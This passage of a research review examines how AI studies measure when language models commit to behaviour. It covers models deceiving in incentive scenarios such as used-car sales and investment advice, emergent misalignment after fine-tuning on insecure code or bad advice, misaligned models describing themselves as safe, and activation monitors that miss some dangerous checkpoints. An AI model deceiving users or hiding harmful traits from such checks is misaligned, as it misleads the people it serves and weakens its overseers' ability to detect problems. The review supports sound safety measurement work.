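Merrill and Srivastava (2026) applied resampling to deception on a much larger scale in *The Point of No Return*. They put four open reasoning models in five situations that gave the models an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so.

| Situation | What counts as deceptive |
|---|---|
| Card game | Playing cards that don't match the announced rank |
| Maze, with a guide paid per instruction | Recommending a move that isn't on a shortest path |
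| Investment advice | Recommending the product with the highest commission and the worst prospects |
| Used-car sale | Concealing or playing down a known defect |
| Job negotiation | Claiming a better competing offer than the real one |

The researchers repeatedly sampled responses to each situation and, when a situation produced both kinds, kept one honest and one deceptive response. This gave 100,000 responses. They then cut each response after selected sentences and sampled 50 continuations from each cut to estimate the rate of deception at that point. To save computation, they searched for the largest change in that rate instead of testing every sentence.

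A deceptive commitment juncture is a sentence that raises the rate by more than 30 percentage points, and an honest one lowers it by more than 30. With 50 continuations on each side, the standard error of a change is at most about 10 points, so noise alone would rarely produce a juncture. But noise could push a true change of 25 points past the 30-point threshold.

| Model | Deceptive responses with a deceptive juncture | Honest responses with an honest juncture |
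|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 58.2% | 21.2% |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 40.6% | 34.1% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 26.1% | 36.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.0% | 71.0% |

On average, the first juncture came 52% to 67% of the way through the reasoning. But in three of the four models, most deceptive responses had no deceptive juncture.

These shares probably depend heavily on how often each model deceives by default. If a model deceives in 80% of its responses, the chance of deception needs a net rise of only 20 points in a deceptive response, but a net fall of 80 points in an honest one. Honest junctures would then be much more common, as they are for GPT-OSS-20B. Its low share of deceptive junctures therefore doesn't show that it turns deceptive gradually, because its chance of deceiving may have been high from the first sentence. Keeping equal numbers of honest and deceptive responses hides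 these default rates.

Merrill and Srivastava acknowledge that a wrong turn in the maze counts as deceptive even if the model misread the map. R1-Distill Qwen-7B had deceptive junctures in 81.8% of its deceptive maze responses, its highest share in any situation. Some of these junctures may be points where it made a navigation error.

People could often recognize the junctures from the text. Merrill and Srivastava showed crowd workers 100 excerpts from deceptive responses. A majority of workers predicted deception for 26.1% of the excerpts that stopped just before the juncture and 78.7% of those that included the juncture sentence. All the responses ended deceptively, so the test doesn't measure how often workers would wrongly predict deception in honest ones.

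Merrill and Srivastava also trained classifiers to recognize deceptive junctures in four situations and tested them in the fifth. Classifiers that used word frequencies had AUCs of 0.47 to 0.54, close to chance. Those that used activations reached 0.65 to 0.71, and adding information about which earlier tokens the model attended to raised this to as much as 0.76. This doesn't establish that activations contain information missing from the text, because the crowd workers did well with the text alone. A language model reading the same sentences would be a fairer comparison than word counts. The classifiers also saw the juncture sentence, so they detected a turn that had already happened rather than predicting one.

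The same study has some causal evidence. The researchers steered a small set of components in R1-Distill Qwen-7B during the first 50 tokens after selected pre-juncture cuts, and the average rate of deception fell from 63.0% to 51.9%. The model could still turn deceptive after the steering stopped.

### Tool decisions that probes predict before any reasoning

The results in *Therefore I am. I Think* seem to support the opposite conclusion. Its probes use activations from before any reasoning to predict whether a model will call an external tool. For Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, their AUC was above 0.90 on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four combinations. The paper suggests that models may decide first and reason afterwards.

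An AUC above 0.90 doesn't mean that the probe gets more than 90% of decisions right. Suppose a share u of prompts lead to a tool call half the time, and the rest are split evenly between those that always lead to one and those that never do. A probe that scores each prompt by its exact tool-call rate then has an AUC of 1 − u²/2.

| Share of coin-flip prompts | AUC of a perfect rate predictor | Decisions it gets right |
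|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 100% |
| 20% | 0.98 | 90% |
| 32% | 0.95 | 84% |
| 45% | 0.90 | 78% |

An AUC of 0.95 is therefore possible even if the model is completely undecided on almost a third of the prompts. In the study, the early probe's predictions matched those of a probe at the end of the reasoning over 80% of the time, and the later probe was almost always right. The mismatches could come from prompts where the reasoning settled the decision, or from the early probe's errors on prompts where it was already settled. Telling these apart requires repeated samples, which the study doesn't report.

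In one of its control experiments, steering the models along an unrelated direction changed no decisions, whereas steering along the tool-call direction changed between 11% and 79% at the strongest setting. If these runs used ordinary random sampling, decisions on prompts where both outcomes were equally likely should have changed about half the time even without steering. Zero changes in 100 runs would put the share of such prompts below about 6%. Almost all the benchmark prompts would then have settled outcomes, which is plausible because many offer either a tool that clearly fits the request or one that clearly doesn't. If the runs used greedy decoding, however, the absence of changes doesn't show how random sampling would affect the decisions.

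The successful steering doesn't show that the decision came before the reasoning. The researchers computed the steering direction from activations recorded before the reasoning but applied it throughout the response, so it could influence every reasoning step. Steering only while the model processes the prompt would be a better test.

About 5% of the way into the reasoning, the probes' AUC also dropped before recovering. A likely reason is that each probe used activations from a single token, and a token in the middle of a sentence may contain little information about the decision. A model reconsidering its decision wouldn't by itself explain the drop, because the text at that point contains the whole prompt and more, so a predictor that used all of it well shouldn't get worse.

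### Whether the findings conflict

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, provide more direct evidence that the difference lies in the prompts. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on MMLU, which mostly requires recall, and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. At several points in the reasoning, they predicted the final answer with a probe that combines activations from many tokens. They also interrupted the models and made them answer immediately.

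On MMLU, both methods predicted the final answer well from the start, long before another language model could find it in the reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, they started near chance and improved as the reasoning progressed. So the same models' answers can be predictable early on one kind of question but not on another. Even when an answer can be predicted early, the model may not be committed to it, since it might give a different answer if run again.

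A forced answer shows what a model would answer at that point, while resampling shows where its reasoning would lead if it continued. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly made GPT-OSS-20B choose one of four moves while it reasoned about a small grid world. The probability of its eventual move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through.

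Okcu and colleagues use "action commitment" for the point in a response after which the preferred move never changes again. But every finished response has such a point, even if the changes are random. The outcome may not have been fixed there, because the preferred move might still have changed in other continuations. Resampling from that point would show whether it does.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, measured a similar point in Qwen3-4B on simple arithmetic questions. On average, the model's preferred answer settled 17 to 31 tokens before it appeared in the text. They used greedy decoding and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" at each token. This avoids the common mistake of treating agreement between greedy reruns from the middle of a response as evidence of early commitment, when such reruns always reproduce the same ending. The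 comparison still leaves open whether random sampling would have led to a different answer.

The studies of forks and junctures mostly concern prompts with more than one likely outcome. Zur and colleagues selected such prompts for steering, and Merrill and Srivastava kept only situations that had produced both honest and deceptive responses. The tool-use benchmarks did not filter prompts this way. Repeated sampling in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* showed that prompts with one likely outcome and prompts with several can both be common in the same dataset.

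A researcher could test this explanation by running every tool-use prompt 20 times. If the early probe is right on prompts where all 20 runs have the same outcome, and gives intermediate scores on prompts where the outcomes differ, the two sets of findings agree. For the prompts with differing outcomes, she could then resample from points within the reasoning to find where the outcome of each run, calling the tool or not, becomes fixed.

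## Fine-tuned models that show a trait only some of the time

Fine-tuning is further training on a small set of examples, usually to make a finished model better at one task. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. The new model also gave harmful answers, such as praise for Nazis or dangerous medical advice, to questions unrelated to code. This effect, called emergent misalignment, appeared in only about 20% of the answers to the main test questions. The model could have a small chance of answering harmfully on every prompt, or a large chance on a few.

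### Eight questions and a threshold

The main test has eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck and what the model would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes gibberish. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), which reused this evaluation, drew 100 samples per question at a temperature of 1. It also ran 48 further questions that the original team had preregistered.

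A hundred samples give a fairly precise rate for one question, but an average over only eight questions is still imprecise. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) measured models trained on insecure code with three random seeds, at two points in training, and found rates between 1.75% and 5.25%. For the highest rate, an interval that accounts for the choice of questions runs from 0 to 15%. Results also vary a lot by question. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), training on insecure code rather than secure code lowered the average alignment score by 32 points on a question about the model's one wish, but by only 2 points on a complaint about a husband.

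Later work replaced the insecure code with bad advice. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* introduced datasets that produce misalignment more consistently and coherently. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on harmful medical, financial and sports advice still gave acceptable answers in most samples. They gave misaligned answers 27%, 35% and 27% of the time, respectively, on 168 prompts with eight samples each.

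### What a partial rate predicts about the spread

A partial rate has at least three possible explanations. The trait may be weak but present throughout, so that all the model's answers are slightly worse and a few fall below the threshold. The model may switch between two characters, writing some responses as the usual assistant and others as a harmful one. Or the trait may depend on the prompt, so that the rate reflects how many of the test prompts bring it out.

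| Explanation | Judge scores for one prompt | Differences between prompts | Activation scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak trait everywhere | One group, a little below the original model's, with a tail under 30 | Small | One group, shifted slightly toward misalignment |
| Switch between characters | Two groups, one of them where the original model's scores lie | Small, if the switch ignores the prompt | Two groups that match the judge's |
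| Trait tied to certain prompts | One group, high or low depending on the prompt | Large | Similar within a prompt, different between prompts |

Yes/no labels can identify only the last of these, from its between-prompt variance. A weak trait and a switch that ignores the prompt both produce only within-prompt variance, so telling them apart requires graded scores.

Combinations are possible too. A cue in the prompt could raise the probability of a switch, for example.

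### Lower scores among answers that pass

If fine-tuning only added a harmful character, every answer would either be as good as before or count as misaligned. The misaligned answers would then account for the entire drop in the average alignment score, and published averages are enough to check whether they do.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the original model's average alignment score was 94.3. The six insecure-code measurements averaged 7.4 points lower, with 3.4% of answers misaligned. Even if every misaligned answer had scored zero, those answers would account for only 3.2 of the 7.4 points. The coherence scores didn't fall, so incoherent answers probably don't explain the rest.

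The figures in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* support the same conclusion. Averaged over the eight questions, the insecure-code model scored 13 points below the secure-code one. Its misaligned answers, 7.5% of the total, can explain at most 7 of those points. A clean switch therefore does not fully explain the results of either experiment. The other answers may all have become slightly worse, or some may form a separate group with middling scores. A histogram of the scores for each question would distinguish between these possibilities.

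*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* also measured how fine-tuning changed the relative probability of answers in fixed pairs, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. The misaligned answer gained on at least 49 of 50 pairs for all three models, and on nine of ten held-out pairs. This seems to favor a weak trait present in every response, but a model that switches to a harmful character in, say, 30% of its responses would produce the same result, because harmful answers would become more likely on every prompt. The result is mainly evidence against a trait that only a few prompts bring out, and even that evidence is limited because the misaligned answers came from the medical model's own outputs.

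Most of the evidence for a switch between characters comes from steering experiments. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a "toxic persona" feature in the activations that could raise or lower misalignment. Some of the misaligned reasoning models also produced chains of thought that referred to a "bad boy persona". In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) raised the misalignment rate of normal models to as much as 62% by steering single features, and brought misaligned models back to nearly their original rates.

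These experiments show that persona features affect how often harmful answers appear, but not that an unsteered model's responses fall into two kinds. To show that, researchers would need to find that the feature is high in the samples that turn out harmful, even before any harmful words appear, and normal in the other samples for the same prompt.

### Misalignment that appears with a cue

The strongest evidence that misalignment depends on the prompt comes from attempts to remove it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. On the eight standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the training data. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the training data, the rate rose to 25%. With the same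 system prompt, the rate was 22.3% when insecure code made up 20% of the training data.

Another experiment used recipes, with poisonous ingredients only in the fish dishes. A GPT-4o model trained on 20% poisonous recipes gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

*ContextLift* (2026) found a similar effect with bad advice. Without a countermeasure, 34 to 38% of answers were misaligned. Mixing in general safety data reduced this to between 1.9% and 5.6%, but a single sentence that mentioned the training domain raised it to 18.9% for security, 41.9% for legal and 58.2% for medical advice.

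A test without the right cue can therefore miss most of the trait. However, the cue doesn't make the model committed to the trait, since more than nine in ten samples on the fishing prompt were still acceptable. Dependence on the prompt explains why the rate differs so much between tests, but it doesn't show whether the samples for one cued prompt form two groups or one.

Prompts can affect misalignment even when they contain no deliberate cue. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment differed more between tasks, such as tutoring and critique, than between subject areas. It also differed between prompts with the same task and subject.

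### Harmful models that describe themselves as safe

If fine-tuning gives a model a single harmful character, that character should also appear when the model describes itself. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, tested this by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets. They asked each model 350 questions on topics such as discrimination and dangerous advice, first once each and then ten times each. GPT-4o mini rated the responses from 1 to 5, and those above 3 counted as harmful.

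The models also read two descriptions of AI systems, one safe and one harmful, and chose the one they resembled more.

| Training data | Questions with a harmful response in ten runs | Chose the harmful description |
|---|---|---|
| Financial, sports and medical advice (three models) | 87 to 93% | 96 to 100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Legal advice | 92% | 0% |

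Weckauff and colleagues call the first three models coherent personas and the other three inverted personas. The same division appeared when the models had to pick out their own responses. The financial model identified 99% of its very harmful responses as its own, while the insecure-code model identified 14%. The pattern was weaker in Llama 3.1 70B.

This is hard to reconcile with a switch that works the same way on every prompt. A model with such a switch would describe itself as harmful about as often as it gave harmful answers, but the security model never did and the financial model almost always did. The contrast may be less extreme than it looks, because each reported choice is the majority of ten runs. If a model chose the harmful description in 80% of runs, that description would win the majority 97% of the time.

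The share of questions that draw at least one harmful response in ten runs can be high even when each response is unlikely to be harmful. A model with a 10% chance of a harmful response to every question would reach a share of 65%, the figure for insecure code. A 30% chance would give 97%, the figure for security advice. If a model were committed on every question, its share would be the same with one run as with ten. All the models had a lower share with one run, so none was committed on every question. Taking the worst of ten ratings also gives a noisy judge ten chances to overrate the harm in a borderline response. For insecure code, a single-run share near 10% would mean that the model had similar rates of harmful responses on all questions, while a share near 65% would mean that it consistently gave harmful responses to some questions and harmless responses to the rest.

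Weckauff and colleagues also computed one direction in the activations for harmful responses and another for self-descriptions. The two directions were nearly perpendicular in every model, including those whose behavior and self-description agreed. The researchers suggest that this explains how a harmful model can describe itself as safe, but it can't explain why behavior and self-description agree in some models and not in others.

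### What the measured rate depends on

Published rates vary partly because the tests differ. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?*, an ICML paper, examined why studies disagree about whether mixing in harmless data prevents emergent misalignment, and traced much of the disagreement to the length of the test prompts. Longer prompts substantially changed the measured misalignment of Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, so a countermeasure that works on short questions may not work on long ones.

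The judge's instructions also affect which responses count as showing the trait. A common version, reproduced in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), has the judge rate only how well a response fits "human values". A model trained on risky financial advice can then fail the question about a quick buck just by giving more such advice. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) therefore counts only responses outside the training domain.

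Hao and Andrews (2026), in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, told the judge what data the model was trained on. They asked it to ignore responses that only continued the training task, such as a model trained on fiction answering a serious question with a story. This lowered the measured rates of misalignment for the small Qwen models they tested. Jan Betley replied that he had checked the original judge instructions by hand for GPT-4o, and that counting such responses matters less for showing that the effect exists than for comparing its strength between models.

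Judges differ mainly on which answers cross the threshold for misalignment. In *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026), GPT-4o's alignment scores correlated at about 0.95 with those of two other judges, but its agreement with them on which answers were misaligned, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.90 for one and 0.76 for the other. Comparisons depend less on the threshold than absolute rates do. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) varied the threshold between 20 and 40 for about half a million responses, and the direction of change stayed the same in over 96% of comparisons.

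A low rate is also weak evidence of harmful training. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026), Gupta, Nutter and colleagues tested models trained on harmless but unusual preferences. They found that 5.9% of coherent answers were misaligned for one dataset and 4.5% for another, similar to the rates others had reported for models trained on insecure code. They generated 1,200 answers per model, and the coherence filter removed almost a quarter of them for the first dataset.

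A fine-tuned model can have a rate of zero on a standard set of questions and still have changed in other ways. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight behaviors separately in 104 fine-tuned models, with ten samples per open-ended prompt. Among pairs of models with identical rates on the eight standard questions, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behavior, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result). Models fine-tuned on insecure code had an average rate of zero on the standard questions, but their discrimination score still rose by 0.18.

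### Monitoring seven traits during training

Sampling and judging hundreds of answers throughout training takes a lot of compute. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) instead tries to predict the misalignment rate from activations, in four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

1. Before fine-tuning, they built directions for seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, willingness to accept correction, sycophancy and confidence.
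2. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model, averaged the activations at the last prompt token and projected the average onto each direction.
3. A statistical model, fitted to earlier fine-tuning runs, turned the seven changes since the start of training into a predicted misalignment rate. A prediction above 6% raised an alarm.

The test covered 468 checkpoints (saved stages of training) from 36 runs on new datasets. The measured misalignment rate was above 6% at 217 of them.

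| What the monitor uses | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms at safe checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| All seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| The main axis of change in the seven traits | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| One direction for an "evil" persona | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Overall size of the activation change | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The 2% false-alarm rate is low partly because of the test set. One of the three datasets never made these models misaligned, and it contributed 156 of the 251 safe checkpoints and no false alarms. All five false alarms came from the other 95 safe checkpoints, which were from runs that later became dangerous, so the rate among those was about 5%. Most real fine-tuning is also harmless, and if only 1% of checkpoints were dangerous, about two in three alarms would be false even at the published error rates.

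The monitor gave little advance warning. In 16 of the 24 dangerous runs, the alarm came at the same checkpoint as the rise in misaligned answers. It came earlier in four runs and later in four. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend using the monitor, which takes little compute, to decide when to run a full behavioral test.

The detector's accuracy also depends on the training method and the model. After full fine-tuning, which changes all of a model's parameters, the detector missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. On a larger Qwen model, it missed all of them until the researchers refitted it. It also failed on models that were already misaligned at the start.

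The monitor averages prompt-end scores over many prompts, so it could give the same prediction for a model that is harmful in 20% of samples on every prompt as for one that is always harmful on 20% of the prompts.

### Activation shifts without visible behavior

Sometimes the activations change while the answers still look normal. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, the toxic-persona feature rose when as little as 5% of the training data was incorrect. An informal experiment trained two small Llama models on good medical advice mixed with different doses of bad advice, and measured how far their activations shifted from those of a model trained only on good advice. The shift at a 5% dose was already 28% as large as the shift at the full dose, but judges flagged hardly any answers until bad advice made up at least half of the data.

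The 28% is hard to interpret without a baseline. Two models trained on different samples of good advice would also end up some distance apart. If that distance were a quarter of the full-dose distance, the 5% dose would have added almost nothing.

One interpretation is that the shift is an early form of the trait, which ordinary questions don't yet bring out. Dubiński and colleagues found that 5% insecure code was enough to cause misaligned answers when the prompt asked for a Python string. In a more controlled example, *Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained models on documents about fictional characters with two behaviors, such as a rubber duck that explains science and discourages human friendships. In 100 samples, the trained models never discouraged friendships. But one of them did so in 45% of samples when a prompt told it to explain science like a rubber duck,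 even though the prompt didn't mention friendships. The same prompts had no such effect on models that weren't trained on the documents.

The other interpretation is a false positive, in which the activations changed for reasons unrelated to misalignment. Nghiem and colleagues trained models on the same questions about extreme sports with either dangerous or harmless answers. In two of the four models, training on the harmless answers moved the activations 65% and 72% as far as training on the dangerous ones, while misalignment stayed below 0.5%. A large shift on its own is therefore poor evidence of a hidden trait. The pattern across the seven traits was more informative, with false alarms at only 0.9% of safe checkpoints in this experiment.

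A researcher could separate the two interpretations by training several models on data in which 5% of the answers are harmful, and several controls on the same prompts with only harmless answers. She would first record each model's shift along the misalignment direction. Then she would sample all the models repeatedly, both on ordinary prompts and on prompts with cues from the training data. Finally, she would give them all the same further training on harmful data.

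If the shift is an early trait, models with larger shifts should give more harmful answers to the cued prompts, or become misaligned after fewer steps of further training. Removing the shift from their activations should reduce the harm. If the shift is a false positive, the models should behave like controls whose activations moved equally far.

She also needs enough samples to rule out a trait that is already visible but rare. For a true rate of 0.5%, that means about 600 responses. If she finds no harmful answers under any cue, some doubt would remain, because she may not have tried the right one.

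## What repeated sampling costs and how to reduce it

Ruling out a trait that appears in 0.5% of responses takes about 600 samples, and finding the point where a single response turns can take thousands more. A researcher with a limited budget has to decide how many prompts to use, how many times to run each one and when to stop.

### What the researcher pays for

If N is the number of prompts, K the number of samples per prompt and L the average response length in tokens, then

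total cost = N × prompt reading + N × K × (L × cost per token + judging + activation capture)

Generating the responses usually takes the most time, because the model has to run once for every token it generates. It can process a prompt much faster, since it handles many tokens at the same time.

The formula counts each prompt once because it assumes prompt caching, in which the software stores the results of processing a prompt and reuses them for every sample. With a 2,000-token prompt and ten samples, the model processes 2,000 prompt tokens instead of 20,000. But if each response is 1,000 tokens long, the model still generates 10,000 tokens. The judge must also process every response, although its instructions can be cached. If the judge is much larger than the tested model, running it can cost more than generating the responses.

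Prompt caching doesn't affect the randomness of the samples. Some software also caches finished responses and returns them when it receives the same request again. That would make any model look perfectly committed, so the researcher should turn response caching off.

Capturing activations adds little compute because the model already calculates them when it generates text, but storage can be a problem. For a model with 32 layers and 4,096 two-byte numbers per layer, saving every layer for every token of 1,000 responses with 1,000 tokens each takes about 262 gigabytes. Saving only each response's average takes about 262 megabytes, but the researcher then can't plot scores token by token.

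She also needs access to the model's internals, which companies don't normally give for closed models. She could run the text through an open model instead, but would then get that model's activations.

### Three scales of sampling

Sampling ten responses to each of 100 prompts produces 1,000 responses. The sentence-by-sentence method in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* draws ten continuations after every sentence of those responses. If each response has 50 sentences (an invented figure), that makes 500,000 continuations.

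The number of tokens grows less steeply, because each continuation generates only the missing sentences, which average about half of the response. With 20 tokens per sentence, the first procedure generates 1 million tokens and the second about 245 million. Without caching, the model would also have to reprocess about 255 million tokens of partly written responses.

Forking analysis resamples at every token, which Zur and colleagues say takes "on the order of millions of tokens" for one response. By a rough calculation, a 200-token response takes 1.2 million tokens if each position has two candidate tokens and each candidate gets 30 continuations averaging 100 tokens. The total grows with the square of the response's length, because a longer response has more positions to resample from and more text to regenerate at each one.

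| Procedure, for 1,000-token responses | Responses or continuations | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
| Ten samples for each of 100 prompts | 1,000 | 1 million |
| Ten continuations after each sentence of those responses | 500,000 | 245 million |
| Forking analysis of one response | 60,000 | 30 million |
| Forking analysis of all 1,000 responses | 60 million | 30 billion |

The researcher can avoid most of this sampling by tracing only responses to prompts with mixed outcomes, and by testing a few cuts before deciding where to look more closely. This coarse search can miss a rise in the rate if the rate falls back before the next cut.

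### Dividing a fixed budget

The best way to spend 1,000 responses depends on the question. Miller shows that the variance of the estimated average rate is (B + W/K)/N, where B is the between-prompt variance and W the within-prompt variance. If the total number of responses T = N × K is fixed, this becomes

variance of the average = (B × K + W) / T

This is smallest when K is 1, because a response to a new prompt reduces both the sampling noise and the error from the choice of prompts, while a second response to a prompt already used reduces only the sampling noise.

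The table uses Miller's earlier example, where B is 1/12 and W is 1/6.

| Prompts | Samples each | Standard error of the average rate | Standard error for one prompt with a rate of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.6 points | 50 points |
| 500 | 2 | 1.8 points | 35 points |
| 100 | 10 | 3.2 points | 16 points |
| 20 | 50 | 6.6 points | 7 points |

One sample per prompt gives the most precise average but can't separate W from B. *Brittlebench* (2026), which measures how rewording affects scores, ran each version of each item once, so its estimate of the effect of wording also includes any variation between runs. The paper therefore treats that estimate as an upper bound. Haase and colleagues warn that single-sample studies can overestimate the effect of prompts for the same reason.

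Two samples per prompt are enough to estimate W across a whole test. For yes/no outcomes, W is half the rate at which two samples of the same prompt disagree. With 500 prompts in Miller's example, about a third of the pairs would disagree, and the estimate of W would be 0.167 with a standard error of 0.01. But two samples give little information about any one prompt, because a model with a rate of 0.5 gives two matching outcomes half the time.

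The table also assumes that new prompts are free. If a researcher has to write and check each one, the variance for a given total cost is lowest at

K = √((W / B) × (cost of a new prompt / cost of a sample))

In Miller's example, the variance within prompts (W) is twice the variance between them (B). If a new prompt costs as much as 50 responses, ten samples per prompt is best, even for estimating the average. If the set of prompts is fixed, only repeated sampling can reduce the noise, but more repeats soon stop helping much. In the same example, taking two samples per prompt instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and taking four cuts it by half, but no number of samples can cut it by more than two thirds.

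Repeats are more valuable for comparing two models on the same prompts. The same prompts tend to be hard for both models, so much of the between-prompt variance cancels out and most of what remains is sampling noise. Wang compared two training runs from the same starting point on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. The standard error due to the choice of tasks was about a sixth of the standard error due to sampling. Averaging 36 answers per task would therefore let a researcher detect differences about a quarter as large as with one answer. By contrast, in Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one to ten answers per question would reduce the smallest detectable difference only from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

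If a model answers "yes" or "no" in its first token, Miller recommends reading the probability of each token directly, which gives the expression rate in one run without sampling. This doesn't work if the model reasons before it answers, because the probability then depends on which reasoning it wrote.

Taking more samples also can't correct for the choice of judge or temperature. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates noise that shrinks with averaging, such as differences between items, prompt wordings and runs, from the effects of temperature, model and scoring method. A researcher has to repeat the test with other settings to measure those effects.

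### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough

Drawing a fixed number of samples wastes money on prompts where the first few responses are enough to answer the question. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, developed for factory quality control, updates the likelihood ratio after each observation and stops sampling when the ratio crosses a threshold.

A test to distinguish a rate of 0.95 from a rate of 0.5 with error rates of 5% has an upper threshold of 0.95/0.05, or 19, and a lower threshold of 1/19. As before, each response with the trait multiplies the ratio by 1.9, and each response without it divides the ratio by ten.

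- Five straight positives give 1.9⁵, or 24.8, and the test stops in favor of 0.95. Four give only 13.0.
- Two negatives among the first four responses bring the ratio to 0.036 or less, below 1/19, and the test stops in favor of 0.5.
- After one negative among the first five responses, the test needs nine positives to stop in favor of 0.95.

| True rate | Average number of responses | Share of tests that favor 0.95 |
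|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | About 5 | 4% |
| 0.8 | About 9 | 61% |
| 0.95 | About 6 | 98% |

A test with a fixed number of samples would need 11 to keep both errors below 5%, so stopping early saves about half of the responses when the true rate is one of the two being compared. The main weakness is that the error rates apply only to true rates of 0.5 and 0.95. As the middle row shows, the test classifies a model with a rate of 0.8 as committed more often than not. To distinguish 0.95 from 0.8 with the same error rates, the test needs 18 straight positives.

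Two early negatives also don't mean that the model is undecided, since it might never show the trait. A mirrored test that compares a rate of 0.05 with 0.5 can check for this. Running both tests raises the chance of wrongly calling a model committed, in either direction, to about 8% when its true rate is 0.5.

Stopping early also distorts the estimated rate. A model with a true rate of 0.95 starts with five straight positives 77% of the time, and if sampling stops there, the observed rate is 100%. Sequential stopping is therefore better suited to classifying prompts than to estimating rates, which should use a fixed number of samples. Drawing responses five at a time saves fewer samples than drawing them singly but finishes sooner on hardware that can generate several at once.

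### Traits that haven't appeared yet

Suppose n samples contain no response with the trait. If the true rate is p and the samples are independent, the probability of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3 / n

With 300 clean samples, the rate is probably below 1%, and with 3,000 it is probably below 0.1%. At n = 10 the approximation gives 30% and the exact bound is 26%. (The figure of 31% for the proof prompt earlier came from a two-sided interval, which leaves only 2.5% in each tail.)

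The bound holds only if the judge never misses the trait. If the judge catches only 80% of cases, the bound rises to 3.75/n. The bound also depends on how the samples are spread across prompts. Three thousand clean responses from 300 prompts show that the average rate on those prompts is probably below 0.1%. But if the model always behaves the same way on a given prompt, the responses provide only 300 independent observations, and the bound for new prompts is 1%.

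A bound of 0.1% can still leave a serious risk in a product with a million users. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, drew 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests from five open models. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests with one greedy response each, and at least one harmful answer to 74.0% with 10,000 samples each. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

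Large samples give a judge many chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, it would flag at least one response on 63% of the requests even if the model always refused. For Olmo, 82% of requests had no flagged responses, so the judge's average false-alarm rate on Olmo's responses can't be much above one in 50,000. False alarms could explain the 74.0% for Llama only if the judge were much less reliable on Llama's responses.

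### Making rare responses common

Sampling 10,000 responses to every request means generating over three million responses per model. Angell and colleagues reduce this number with importance sampling. They steer the model along a trait direction so that it shows the trait more often, sample from the steered model, and then correct for the steering.

Each response x gets a weight, the probability that the original model would write it divided by the probability that the distorted model would. The estimated rate is

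p ≈ (1/k) × Σ [original probability of x / distorted probability of x] × h(x)

where k is the number of responses and h(x) is 1 if the response shows the trait and 0 otherwise. In an invented example, the original model writes one particular harmful response with a probability of 0.001 and the steered model writes it with a probability of 0.5. Its weight is 0.002. If it appears in 50 of 100 steered samples, the estimate is 50 × 0.002/100, or 0.001. Ordinary sampling would most likely have produced no harmful response in 100 tries.

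Strong steering makes the trait common, but it can produce text that the original model would almost never write, so a few responses with large weights dominate the estimate. To avoid this, Angell and colleagues' method can mix the two models' token probabilities, or steer only the first tokens and let the original model finish. They report estimates that match those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method also worked for sycophancy and hallucination, on 20 ordinary but leading prompts for each trait.

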